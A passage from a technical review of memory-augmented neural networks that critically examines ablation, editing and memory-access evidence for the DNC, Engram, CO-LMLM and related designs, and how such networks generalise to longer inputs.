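In the bAbI experiments, each entry of $d$ had a 10% chance of being zero. After training, the bypass works at full strength again. Franke and colleagues also removed the link matrix and added *normalisation*, which keeps the controller's signals within a steady range. They trained each new version five times on all 20 bAbI tasks together. The first row below comes from the 2016 DNC paper:

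| Version | Wrong answers (mean ± spread across runs) |
|---|---|
| Original DNC | 16.7% ± 7.6 |
| No link matrix | 17.6% ± 1.6 |
| No link matrix, normalisation | 13.6% ± 3.3 |
| No link matrix, bypass dropout | 9.7% ± 2.9 |
| No link matrix, both | 6.3% ± 2.7 |

Bypass dropout cut the error from 17.6% to 9.7%, which fits the idea that the bypass was keeping the networks from learning to use their memory. But dropout was invented to stop networks from memorising their training examples, and the failed runs had done just that, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the memory. Applying the same dropout elsewhere in the network would have helped to separate the two effects. For the version with both changes, Franke and colleagues plot how the network uses its memory during a single story. The memory's influence peaks when the network has to answer, and the network skips words such as articles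 when it writes to memory.

Encouraging a network to use its memory doesn't determine how it uses it. On one bAbI task, in which the network has to infer an animal's colour from another animal of the same kind, the error stayed at about 52% even with both changes. Many of these stories mention the right colour more than once. A network that always picks the most frequent colour, and guesses when there is a tie, gets about 58% of the training stories right. Franke and colleagues then pretrained a later version of their network on altered stories with more varied colours and animals, which makes counting less useful. After further training on the original stories, it made practically no errors on this task.

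Other designs restrict the controller permanently. Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) made the controller partly non-recurrent, which limits how much information it can carry forward by itself. The paper on the Kanerva Machine, another memory-augmented network, uses as a baseline a DNC whose controller has no direct output. This removes the bypass in the equation above, but a controller that writes before it reads could still pass its own answer through a memory slot.

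### Repairing the DNC one fault at a time

Csordás and Schmidhuber developed a fix for each of three faults in the DNC's memory: distorted searches, leftover content in freed slots and blurred links. They then trained networks with different combinations of the fixes.

- **Masks** limit a search to part of each slot. No entry of the mask can fall below a small minimum (0.1 in their experiments), because a zero would also block the training signal.
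- **Wiping** multiplies a slot's content by the same factor that lowers its usage number when the network frees it. On its own this would do nothing to the search, since cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and a slot shrunk to a thousandth of its size would score the same as before. It works because the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the shrunken vector is much smaller than that constant, its score drops to nearly zero.
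- **Sharpening** raises the weights obtained from the links to a power and rescales them, like the last step of the NTM's location-based addressing.

On bAbI, the results after half a million training steps were:

| Version | Wrong answers (mean ± spread across runs) |
|---|---|
| Standard DNC | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| All three fixes | 11.0% ± 3.8 |
| No masks | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
| No wiping | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
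| No sharpening | 9.5% ± 1.6 |

Leaving out the masks lost most of the improvement, while leaving out either of the other fixes did no harm. But on repeated copying, wiping and sharpening made the long version solvable, and masks added little. On associative recall, where the network has to output the item that follows a given one, masks sped up learning and sharpening slowed it down. Csordás and Schmidhuber suggest that copying requires stepping through slots in the order they were written, whereas following an object through a story takes many separate searches, and what the network wrote next is usually irrelevant. This agrees with Franke and colleagues' finding that bAbI networks perform nearly as well without the link matrix.

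So whether a part of the memory matters depends on the task as well as the design. Csordás and Schmidhuber write that masks and wiping helped in every experiment, but adding wiping to the other two fixes raised the bAbI error from 10.5% to 11.0%, a difference too small to mean much. They did not test any of the fixes alone on bAbI, so the table can't show the separate effect of each.

Each row in these tables is for a newly trained network. Comparing the rows shows which parts help a network learn, but a network trained without a part may solve the task differently from one trained with it. Finding out what a particular trained network relies on requires switching off a part of that same network.

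### Switching off a language model's lookup table

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram, the lookup table whose rows a fixed formula selects from the last few tokens, by suppressing its output and leaving the rest of the language model unchanged. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its normal score on standard tests of factual knowledge, with the largest loss on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the question comes with a text that contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

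A second comparison in the same paper complicates this. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on the same data without any table. It has the same total size, 26.7 billion parameters, because the 5.7 billion that the table would take up went to ordinary subnetworks instead. The middle column below applies the retained percentages to the score of the model with the table, on the assumption that this is the version they switched off:

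| Test | With the table | Table switched off | Trained without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |
| C3 (reading comprehension) | 63.6 | about 59 | 60.1 |

The model trained with the table relies on it to answer trivia questions, but a model trained without one answers them nearly as well. The model without a table evidently stores most of this knowledge elsewhere during training.

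The comparison between the two trained models also suggests that the table helps with reasoning. The model with the table scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues explain the gain in reasoning by arguing that the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support, they found that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with the table most resemble those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

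If that is right, the collapse on trivia has another possible cause. The gate that lets the table's output through opens most strongly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great". Earlier research suggests that an ordinary language model takes about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". A model that normally relies on a table for this may fail a trivia question when the table is unavailable because it can no longer identify the person, even if the fact is intact in its other weights. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the model can match words in the question to words in the text. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

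Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model was never trained with its table turned off. Its later layers therefore receive unfamiliar inputs, and some errors may come from this rather than from missing information. The researchers focus on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the two extremes, because tasks that mix several abilities would give noisier results.

### Lesions in a small artificial model

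Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested these problems more closely in small networks trained on about 40,000 artificial facts. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, much as "employer" links Anna to a shipyard. The networks also have to answer two-step questions, such as where Anna's employer is based. The main design runs the same three layers four times and consults a memory between passes. The memory consists of 128 small subnetworks, and a *router* selects two of them at each lookup. (As with Engram, the entries are trained weights.)

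When Niu set the memory's output to zero, recall of single facts fell from 99.8% to 33%, averaged over five networks. The same design trained without a memory also recalled 99.8%. Engram showed the same pattern, but this result has fewer possible explanations because the test covers only facts from the training data.

Niu then switched off the parts separately:

| Part switched off | Single facts recalled | New two-step questions answered |
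|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| All the memory's subnetworks | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| The router | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Feedforward layers outside the memory | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| A random quarter of the subnetworks' parameters | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| A random half of the subnetworks' parameters | 79.1% | 2.0% |

Setting the memory's output to zero left 33% of the facts intact, but setting the subnetworks inside it to zero left only 2%. Both procedures could be described as "switching off the memory", and Niu describes how they differ but doesn't explain why the results are so far apart. Researchers who claim that a network relies on its memory for a certain share of its answers therefore have to say how they removed the memory.

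A large drop in recall after a part is removed also doesn't show that the part holds the facts. Recall is as poor without the router as without the store, but the router has only about 0.15% as many parameters, far too few to hold 40,000 facts. The network needs the router to find them. A small drop doesn't show that a part is unused, either. Removing a quarter of the memory has little effect on recall of single facts, but the network loses more than a third of its two-step answers, which a test of single facts alone would miss.

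Networks can also compensate for a blocked read. Each fact that Niu examined depended mainly on one subnetwork. Suppressing that subnetwork on the first pass alone left recall at 38% to 94%, depending on the network, while suppressing it on every pass left recall at 2% to 46%. Later passes read the same fact again and recover much of what the first pass missed, so an experiment that blocked only one read would underestimate how much the network depends on the memory.

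One way to avoid an unusual internal state is to replace a vector with another real one instead of zeros. Niu replaced the vector that goes into the memory during the second step of a two-step question with the corresponding vector from a different question. This is like asking the network "where is Anna's employer based?" but giving it the vector for Ben's employer at the second step. The network gave the answer to the other question in 92% to 99.5% of cases, depending on which network was tested. Damage could make a network give wrong answers, but it would be unlikely to produce that particular answer so reliably.

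### Changing an entry instead of removing it

Editing a stored fact leaves the rest of the memory in place and allows a more specific prediction. If the edit changes Anna's employer from a shipyard in Oslo to a bakery in Bergen, the answer to "where is Anna's employer based?" should change to Bergen, provided the network uses the edited entry to answer the question.

Niu edited single facts in four network designs, which differed in whether they had a memory and whether they repeated layers, and counted only cases where the edit had worked. Answers to two-step questions changed as predicted in 71% to 96% of cases in the networks with a memory, and in 0% to 30% in those without one. This is good evidence that the networks with a memory look up the edited entry when they answer two-step questions. The comparison between designs is a little less secure, because networks without a memory have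 no such entry, so Niu had to edit their ordinary layers.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this at a realistic scale by editing LongCat-Flash-Lite, a language model with a lookup table similar to Engram. They inserted 2,000 new facts, most of them deliberately false, by changing 9,253 table entries and nothing else. The edits succeeded on 99.5% of the prompts used to make them and on 97.0% of paraphrases not used to make them.

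They then undid some of the changes while the model was running. Undoing only those for the fact in question made the model favour the old answer again, on average, and hurt the success rates almost as much as undoing all 9,253. Undoing an equal number of unrelated changes had no effect. This is a better-controlled test than silencing a whole table, since the entries go back to values the model was trained with. (The unrelated changes matched in number and phrase length, but not in size.)

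The experiment shows that the new facts are in the table, but not that the old ones were. Cai and colleagues capped the target change for each edit at 32 times the length of the vector the table normally supplies at that point, though a cap of 8 times worked about as well. A signal that strong might override a fact stored in the model's other layers. When they undid the edit, the old answer would have returned no matter where the old fact was stored.

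The edited facts were also harder to use in combination. On two-step questions, the model was right 9.5% of the time when it had to answer directly and 36.9% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps trigger the lookups. The table's formula uses only the text, so the model can't look up an entry about Anna's employer until the employer's name appears in the text. Niu's networks don't have this limit because their internal state determines what they look up.

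A formula that depends only on the text does make some failures predictable. About 2% of the unseen paraphrases triggered none of the entries that Cai and colleagues had changed for that fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. Of the 4,000 paraphrases, these 80 produced roughly 60 failures, and the other 3,920 also produced about 60. Anyone with the formula and a list of the edited entries could have identified the 80 without running the model.

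## Explanations built from records of memory access

A record of a network's reads and writes is available as soon as the network produces an answer, so it can help explain the answer even when the network can't be rerun with parts switched off or entries changed. La Rosa and colleagues designed their simplified DNC so that software could automatically turn this record into an explanation by listing the inputs that the network consulted most.

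### From a log to a ranking

Their main test was the Story Cloze Test, in which the network reads a story of four sentences, called *premises*, and chooses the more sensible of two endings. It reads one word at a time. The software then ranks the premises:

1. For each word of the story, it notes which slots received an above-average write weight. This is usually one slot or a few, so most slots end up labelled with a single word.
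2. For each word of the ending that the network chose, it notes the ten slots with the highest read weights.
3. Each time a slot appears among these ten, the premise that its word came from gets one point.
4. The premise with the most points comes first.

If $W_t$ is the set of slots written at word $t$, and $R_{f,h}$ is the set of slots that read head $h$ reads most at word $f$ of the ending, premise $P$ scores

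$$a(P) = \sum_{f}\sum_{h}\sum_{t \in P} \big|W_t \cap R_{f,h}\big|$$

Suppose the ending has two words, and the software records only the top two slots for each. At the first word, the network reads the slots for "coffee" in premise 1 and "roommates" in premise 3. At the second, it reads the slots for "coffee" and "make", both in premise 1. Premise 1 gets three points (75% of the total) and premise 3 gets one (25%).

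The count ignores how strongly the network reads each listed slot, so a read weight of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.01. It also has the problem that a large read weight may not mean a large influence.

The same log would be much less useful for a standard DNC. La Rosa and colleagues made three changes to the design, each of which takes away an ability:

- **The network writes only to the least-used slots.** This keeps the steps apart, but if the milk moves from the fridge to the cupboard, both facts stay in memory. The memory also has to be large (512 slots for these short stories), because once it is full the network starts overwriting its earliest entries, whether or not it still needs them.
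- **Reads don't return to the controller.** They go straight to the final layer, so the network can't use one lookup to decide on the next, as the Memory Network did to find Greg's colour.
- **There is no link matrix.** The network can't step through its slots in the order it wrote them. This change makes the network lighter but doesn't affect the explanations, since the software only needs the final read weights.

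The simplified DNC's accuracy on the test stories was 72.1%, the same as that of an earlier LSTM with four times as many units. On the development stories, which researchers use to choose settings, the LSTM did better (77.1% against 71.3%). In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) expects a full DNC to outperform the simplified one but doesn't compare them, so nobody knows how much the three changes reduce accuracy.

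### Is the top-ranked sentence sufficient?

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020), in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, claim that the sentences found this way are sufficient to reproduce the network's inference. The 2021 paper also calls them *prime implicants*, a term from logic for a set of conditions that guarantees a conclusion and contains no unnecessary ones.

To test this, La Rosa and colleagues gave the network a single premise instead of four and counted how often it chose the same ending as before. The averages over ten runs were:

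| Premise given | Training stories | Development stories | Test stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Bottom-ranked | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

With only two endings to choose from, a coin toss would match the original choice half the time. In 36.2% of the test cases, the supposedly sufficient premise led to the other ending. As a rough model, suppose that the premise settles the choice in a share $s$ of the stories and the network guesses in the rest. Then

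$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s) = 0.638$$

which gives $s \approx 0.28$. On this estimate, the top-ranked premise is sufficient in a little over a quarter of the stories, and a random premise in about a ninth.

So the claim of sufficiency is too strong, although the top-ranked premise carries more information about the choice than a random one. The order of the other three premises means little on the test stories. If each random premise was equally likely to be any of the four, the two middle-ranked premises must average about 52.5%, slightly below the bottom-ranked one.

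(The test may be too harsh in one respect. A one-sentence story is unlike anything in the training data, and some endings only make sense in light of two premises together.)

One of two checks La Rosa adds is to test the explanation method on an untrained network, because a method that works equally well on trained and untrained networks isn't explaining anything the network learned. In the untrained network, the top premise reproduced the choice 56% of the time and the bottom one 55%, so the gap nearly disappears, as it should. But both figures are slightly above chance even though the network has learned nothing, which makes the 63.8% result a little less impressive.

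The other check used a network trained on shuffled labels. The top premise then reproduced the network's choice 52% of the time, and the bottom premise did so more often, apparently 62.8% of the time. La Rosa suggests that when a label is wrong, the network does best by choosing the ending *least* like what it has read from memory. If so, the same pattern of reads can push a network towards an ending or away from it, and counting reads can't show which.

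This happens with correct labels too. In one story, Tim plays with his kites instead of studying for a test. The software gave the sentence about the kites 56.8% of the points, so it had found the most relevant premise. But the network still chose the ending in which Tim aces the test.

In another example from La Rosa and colleagues, a woman meets a boy in an online game, they talk every day, they fall in love, and they meet in person. The third and fourth premises got 36% and 39% of the points. When the researchers changed the fourth to "They never met in person", the network's confidence in the happy ending fell from 89% to 61%. Changing the third as well reversed the network's choice. But rewriting the second premise, which had 21% of the points, made no difference, so a premise's share of the reads is a poor measure of its effect.

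The ranking also depends on how many slots the software notes at each step. On the development stories, the top premise reproduced the choice 75.6% of the time when the software noted one slot per step and 71.1% when it noted 25. When it noted every slot above the median, the figure fell to 40.0%, below the 48.9% for the bottom premise. La Rosa and colleagues say that there is no general rule for choosing this setting. (All ten scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/45, so they may come from a small number of stories.)

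### A maze with a known right answer

Nobody knows for certain which premise a network *should* rely on, so La Rosa and colleagues also used a task where the relevant input is known. In a T-maze, an agent walks along a corridor and must turn north or south at the end. In their version, the agent sees a symbol at every step, but only one symbol indicates the correct turn, and the agent can identify the step where it appears from its starting position.

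The software checked whether the slot for that step was among the two the agent read most. It allowed two because the agent might read the starting instruction just as often. As training went on, the share of matches rose along with the agents' reward, which suggests that the agents learned to solve the maze by looking up the right symbol. The test is lenient, though, because if an agent has filled five slots, two chosen at random will include the right one 40% of the time.

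La Rosa also found that the method works less well for single inputs than for groups of inputs. The highest scores for individual words can fall on later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence, because the LSTM controller carries information about earlier words forward in its state. Adding up the scores for a whole premise hides some of this, but the method could still credit a later premise with information carried over from an earlier one.

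The network may also bypass its memory when making a prediction. La Rosa and colleagues use bypass dropout to discourage this, but they acknowledge that it could still happen for some predictions and that it is hard to tell when it does. The software would produce a ranking even when the network had ignored the memory.

La Rosa compares the rankings with those of LIME, a general-purpose tool that removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. LIME mostly highlights words in the endings, which La Rosa considers a weakness because the user wants to know which premise mattered. However, the endings may be what the network responds to most strongly, and a ranking that scores only premises can't show this.

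### Memory Wrap: stored images as examples

*Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) avoids the carry-over problem by giving up learned writing. Memory Wrap replaces the last layer of an image classifier. Whenever the network classifies an image, it also receives 100 random training images, about ten for each of the ten classes. The earlier layers, called the *encoder*, convert each image into a vector separately, so each memory slot holds information about only one training image.

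The network then measures the cosine similarity $s_j$ between the new image and each stored one. It turns the similarities into read weights with *sparsemax*, a relative of softmax that can give weights of exactly zero:

$$w_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. Because similarities below $\tau$ get a weight of 0, only a few stored images contribute to the read vector. A small final network uses this vector and the new image's own vector to choose a class.

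To explain a choice, the software runs the classifier on each stored image with a positive weight. The highest-weighted image that the classifier puts in the same class as the new image serves as an *explanation by example*. The highest-weighted image that it puts in another class serves as a *counterfactual*, a similar image that gets a different answer.

The stored images with the highest read weights can reveal what a classifier responds to. La Rosa trained a classifier on digits whose background colours were correlated with the right answer. The stored images it weighted most had the same background as the new image but often showed a different digit, which exposed the classifier's reliance on colour. This reliance is easier to see in pictures than in a list of read weights, although a person still has to guess which shared feature matters.

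Unlike the simplified DNC, Memory Wrap can improve accuracy, at least when training data are scarce. These results are for photographs of house numbers, with MobileNet as the encoder:

| Training images | Ordinary classifier | Memory Wrap | Memory Wrap, no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.7% | 66.9% | 60.6% |
| 2,000 | 70.9% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| 5,000 | 85.5% | 88.7% | 88.8% |

On CIFAR10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the gain with 5,000 training images was similar to that on house numbers, from 72.8% to 75.3%. With 1,000 images, it was much smaller than on house numbers. With the full set of house numbers, Memory Wrap no longer had an advantage, scoring 95.6% against 96.0% for the ordinary classifier.

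The last column shows the results when the final network receives only the read vector and so must rely on the stored images. With 5,000 house numbers, removing the bypass does not hurt performance. It does more harm when images of different classes look alike. La Rosa reports that on two sets of more varied photographs, the version without a bypass did worse than the ordinary classifier for two of the encoders.

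La Rosa and colleagues tested the explanations by checking how often the stored image with the highest weight got the same class as the new image. For house numbers, the classes matched 84.3%, 90.8% and 94.6% of the time with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 training images, compared with about 12% for a stored image picked at random. These scores show that the examples agree with the prediction, but not that they caused it. If the encoder places images of the same class close together, the scores would be high even if the final network did not use its memory. A more direct test would be to replace the top image with one from another class and see whether the answer changes.

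The counterfactuals are more clearly useful, as a warning of likely mistakes. In La Rosa's thesis, the network trained on 5,000 house numbers used no counterfactual images for 57% of the inputs, and it was right on 97.8% of those. When the image with the highest weight was a counterfactual, the network was right only 39.8% of the time (the 2021 paper gives 49.0%). The warning works whether or not the stored images caused the answer.

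### Memories that people can read

Images and words are easy to recognise, but the slots in both of these networks hold vectors. Some recent language models store text instead. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ExplicitLM*, describe a language model with a memory of one million entries, each 16 tokens long. Every layer can consult it. A search with half-keys, like the one in Meta's memory layers, narrows the million entries to 16, and the model then picks one. A read therefore returns a single entry that a person can look at, with no blending. (Training still uses soft weights to work out how to improve the search.)

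A fifth of the entries contain facts from Wikipedia and stay fixed during training. The other 800,000 change as the model trains and are meant to capture patterns of language that are hard to state as facts. They can also be converted into words, but the training objective doesn't require these words to make sense.

The tests covered the fixed facts, which Yu and colleagues kept out of the training data. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, ExplicitLM filled in the missing part of a fact correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary transformer. The two models differed by less than one percentage point in judging whether a statement was true.

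Yu and colleagues then checked whether the model had retrieved a relevant entry. On questions about how two things are related, at least one layer had done so for 71% of the right answers but only 23% of the wrong ones. They conclude that successful retrieval directly contributes to performance. But some questions may be easier both to look up and to answer, which could also explain the gap, and the model gave 29% of its right answers without retrieving any relevant entry.

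Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much the entries matter. At two of the layers that found relevant entries most often, they replaced the model's first choice with the best entry for the question. Accuracy on the same type of question rose from 90.5% to 92.25%. If 77% of the wrong answers lacked a relevant entry, as the earlier figures suggest, the model answered about 7.3% of all questions wrongly without one. The gain of 1.75 percentage points equals roughly a quarter of those errors, though the effect may have been limited because the other layers kept their own choices. So even when every retrieved entry is readable, knowing what the model retrieved is often not enough to explain its answer.

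A person could correct a fixed fact in ExplicitLM by rewriting 16 tokens, and Yu and colleagues present this as one of its main attractions. However, they don't test whether such an edit changes the model's answers. It may not always do so, because the model can also store knowledge in its ordinary weights.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, try to prevent this during training. First, one small model marks the facts in the training text, and another writes a question that each fact answers. For example, in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the first might mark "Warsaw" and the second might write "Where was Marie Curie born?"

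A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training text, but here the training skips the tokens of marked facts, such as "Warsaw", so the model isn't rewarded for memorising them. Instead, it learns to output a special marker where the fact belongs. Software then uses the model's internal vector at that point as a query, finds the closest key in a database and inserts the stored text into the sentence, and the model continues writing. To make the search work, training also pulls each query towards the vector for the matching question and pushes it away from the vectors for other questions.

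The database built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. Each entry pairs a vector key with a piece of text and a reference to its source document, so someone checking an answer can see what text the model retrieved and where it came from.

The scores below are for models with 360 million parameters, all trained on Wikipedia. Rel-LMLM is an earlier design that writes each query out as text, naming an entity and a relation:

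| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| Rel-LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

Blocking the lookups removes practically all of Co-LMLM's advantage. On a test of completing factual statements, Co-LMLM then scores well below the standard model (27.4 against 46.3), although both trained on the same text. This suggests that the standard model memorised facts that Co-LMLM left to its database. As with Engram, some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always been able to use its marker. The separation between model and database also isn't complete, since even with lookups blocked, a larger share of Co-LMLM's claims in written biographies were correct than the standard model's (18.7% against 10.0%).

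When the facts are mostly in the database, removing one doesn't require retraining. Feldman and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some invented facts without losing its other abilities. After they deleted the relevant entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on those facts from that of a model that had never learned them, and its scores on other tasks did not fall. A method that changed the weights instead lowered those scores.

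Deleting a real fact could be harder. The larger version of the database, built from Wikipedia and other web pages, has 2.2 billion entries, and the same fact may appear in many of them in different words. Training skips only the marked facts, so the model may also have memorised any that the marking step missed.

Co-LMLM's queries are vectors, which makes them its least readable part. A log of Rel-LMLM's lookups contains readable queries and results, while in a log of Co-LMLM's only the results are readable. Readable queries seem to hurt performance considerably, as Co-LMLM scored 19.9 points higher than Rel-LMLM on PopQA, although the two models also have different databases, which could account for some of the gap. But Feldman and colleagues also trained a version of Co-LMLM that writes its queries as ordinary questions, and it too did worse than the version with vector queries. It was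 also slower, because it had to write out a question before every lookup.

Feldman and colleagues found that most of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong text, fewer from not looking anything up, and very few from misusing the right text. For short factual answers, the retrieved text usually explains the answer, because the model mostly copies it. A person can see that the model retrieved the wrong city, but to find out why the query matched that entry, they have to compare two vectors that the model learned. The decision whether to look something up is just as hard to inspect, and it is sometimes wrong, since forcing a lookup before every answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

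## Tests on longer inputs and harder problems

A record of memory access covers only inputs the network has already processed. To find out how the network performs on other inputs, researchers usually give it inputs longer than any in its training data, which is a test of *length generalisation*.

New inputs of a familiar length are a weaker test than longer inputs. There are about $10^{48}$ different sequences of 20 eight-bit vectors, so a network that copies unseen ones can't have memorised them all. But it might have learned 20 routines, one for each length from 1 to 20. None of these would cover a sequence of 21 vectors, which a copying loop would handle in the same way as a shorter one. This is why Graves and colleagues called generalisation well beyond the training data the "hallmark" of a learned program.

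### The NTM beyond its training lengths

The copying NTM was trained on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors and tested on sequences of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. It made very few mistakes up to length 50. At length 120 it made a few more small errors and repeated a vector. An LSTM without external memory was also nearly perfect up to length 20, but it failed on longer sequences. The longer the sequence, the fewer vectors it copied correctly before going wrong.

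How bad the result at length 120 looks depends on the scoring. Suppose the network's only error is to repeat a vector exactly halfway through. The first 60 vectors are right, but the other 60 come one step late, so each of their bits has only a 50% chance of matching the target. The network then gets 75% of the bits right, about 50% of the vectors, and 0% of whole sequences.

A second task shows that one part of a learned procedure can generalise while another doesn't. Graves and colleagues trained the NTM to output a sequence a given number of times and then an end marker, using sequences of up to ten vectors and up to ten repetitions. Doubling the sequence length did little harm. When they doubled the number of repetitions instead, the network kept copying fairly accurately but produced an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They suspect this happened because the network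 receives the number of repetitions as a single scaled number, which doesn't extend easily beyond the training range.

An NTM whose controller had no hidden state was trained on associative recall with two to six items and was nearly perfect with up to 12.

### Keeping the controller in familiar states

The DNC often generalises worse than this. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, suspected the controller. On a long input, its hidden state may drift into regions it never reached in training, where its behaviour is unpredictable. They tried two remedies:

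- **Compression** squeezes every number in the controller's state into the range between −1 and 1 at each step.
- **Regularisation** adds a term to the training error that falls when the controller returns to states similar to earlier ones. The term is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the five most similar pairs of states, and it makes up a tenth of the total.

Both remedies encourage the controller to loop through a limited set of states, as a program loops through the same instructions. Ofner and Kern trained DNCs with 50 memory slots on inputs of 5 to 15 items and tested them on 2 to 100, with ten networks for each task and controller. The table gives the longest input at which the median score was above 95%:

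| Task | Ordinary LSTM controller | Controller with no hidden state | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 23 | 39 | 48 |
| Copying | 17 | 41 | 39 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 31 | 37 |
| Adding two sequences item by item | 40 | 43 | 41 |
| Rotating a sequence by half its length | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Evaluating logical formulas | 32 | 0 | 29 |
| Finding every position of a number | 18 | 6 | 17 |

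The remedies roughly doubled the usable length for sorting and copying, and a length of 48 is close to the maximum that 50 slots allow. They didn't help with the last four tasks. Removing the hidden state altogether worked about as well for copying, but networks without it could not learn to evaluate formulas even at the training lengths.

During training, Ofner and Kern regularly measured each network's error on inputs of length 30 and kept the version with the lowest error, so these are not quite tests on unseen lengths. They treated all the controllers alike, so the comparison is fair, but a network chosen without using those measurements might do worse.

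They also compared how the best and worst networks used memory in sorting and copying. Networks that generalised well often used a stable mix of access modes (by content, free space or order of writes), whatever the input. In sorting, they mostly wrote to free slots while the input arrived and switched to content-based access for the output, which suggests they stored everything first and then sorted it. In networks that generalised badly, the mix often varied widely from step to step.

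Ofner and Kern measured this on inputs of 15 items, a length the networks had trained on, so an unstable mix might predict failure on longer inputs before anyone tests them. The evidence is thin because they plotted only the three best and three worst networks of each kind. The unstable mix was also typical of the ordinary controller, so it could be a feature of that controller rather than a cause of failure. Networks that copied well also mixed their modes, but mainly when writing during the output and reading during the input, and copying needs neither.

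The loops were not a reliable sign of success either. They often accompanied good generalisation, but some networks on the search task had them and still failed on longer inputs.

### More steps before answering

A DNC can take *planning steps* between the end of the input and the start of its answer, during which it can still read from and write to its memory. Earlier work allowed no planning steps, or ten for harder tasks. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, argue that a fixed number can't be enough for problems that take longer as they grow. For example, a network with four read heads can make only 40 sharp reads in ten steps, too few to read all 75 connections in a graph of that size.

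They therefore let the number of steps grow with the input. The network got one step per connection for finding shortest paths, and 1.5 steps per point for finding the convex hull of a set of points (the smallest convex polygon that contains them all). They compared these networks with others that had a fixed number of steps, either ten or a larger number.

Networks given ten steps generalised poorly to larger graphs and larger sets of points. Networks with a growing step budget did much better, and only those with the largest fixed budget did nearly as well. For shortest paths, networks with that fixed budget needed four times as much training.

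Results differed on two other problems. On associative recall, ten steps were enough, and more helped little. On minimum cut, which asks for the fewest connections whose removal splits a graph in two, the DNC did not generalise well with any step budget. The best known method needs a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the input size, and training a DNC over such long sequences was slow and unstable.

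Shamshoum and colleagues then varied the number of planning steps after training, from 0 to 300. The shortest-path network trained with ten steps worked only with about 5 to 15. The accuracy of the network trained with the growing budget jumped at roughly one step per connection and stayed high with more steps. This fits a procedure that finishes and then holds its result until the network has to answer.

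Some networks trained identically except for the random seed generalised badly and lacked the plateau. Shamshoum and colleagues suspected that these networks had overfitted to an exact number of steps. They took one such network for associative recall and trained it further with a random number of extra steps, which made the timing of the answer unpredictable. It then generalised much better and developed the plateau. Further training with a fixed number of extra steps, equal to the random average, made no noticeable difference, and this control makes the experiment unusually good evidence about why a network failed to generalise. A similar experiment on shortest paths gave similar results.

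### Giving a trained network more memory

A network can also fail on long inputs because its memory is full. Enlarging the memory of a trained DNC, as its designers did, doesn't always help. When Ofner and Kern increased the memory from 50 slots to 500, their ordinary DNC's copying limit fell from 17 items to 10. With both remedies, the limit rose from 39 items to 150. Shamshoum and colleagues increased the memory of their shortest-path network from 200 slots to 1,000, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero even on small graphs.

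They traced the collapse to the softmax in content-based addressing. Suppose one slot matches the key perfectly, all the others have a similarity of 0, and the key strength is 6. With 200 slots, the matching slot gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 199} \approx 0.67$$

With 1,000 slots, the matching slot gets a weight of only 0.29, because the 800 additional irrelevant slots each take a small share. Dividing the key strength by 0.65, the value that was found to work for this enlargement, raises the weight to 0.91. With this correction, the same trained network could handle much larger graphs, so its earlier failures were largely due to addressing rather than to not having learned a general method.

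### Ranking tasks by the memory they need

The theory of computation offers a way to predict which networks should pass. The *Chomsky hierarchy* ranks problems by the simplest kind of machine that can solve them. A machine with a fixed number of states can check whether a string has an even number of *b*s. Reversing a string of any length requires adding a stack to that machine, and writing a string out twice requires a tape on which the machine can reach every cell.

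Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether trained networks follow this ranking. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. The scores below are the percentage of output symbols that each design's best run got right. Guessing would give 50%, or 20% for arithmetic and sorting.

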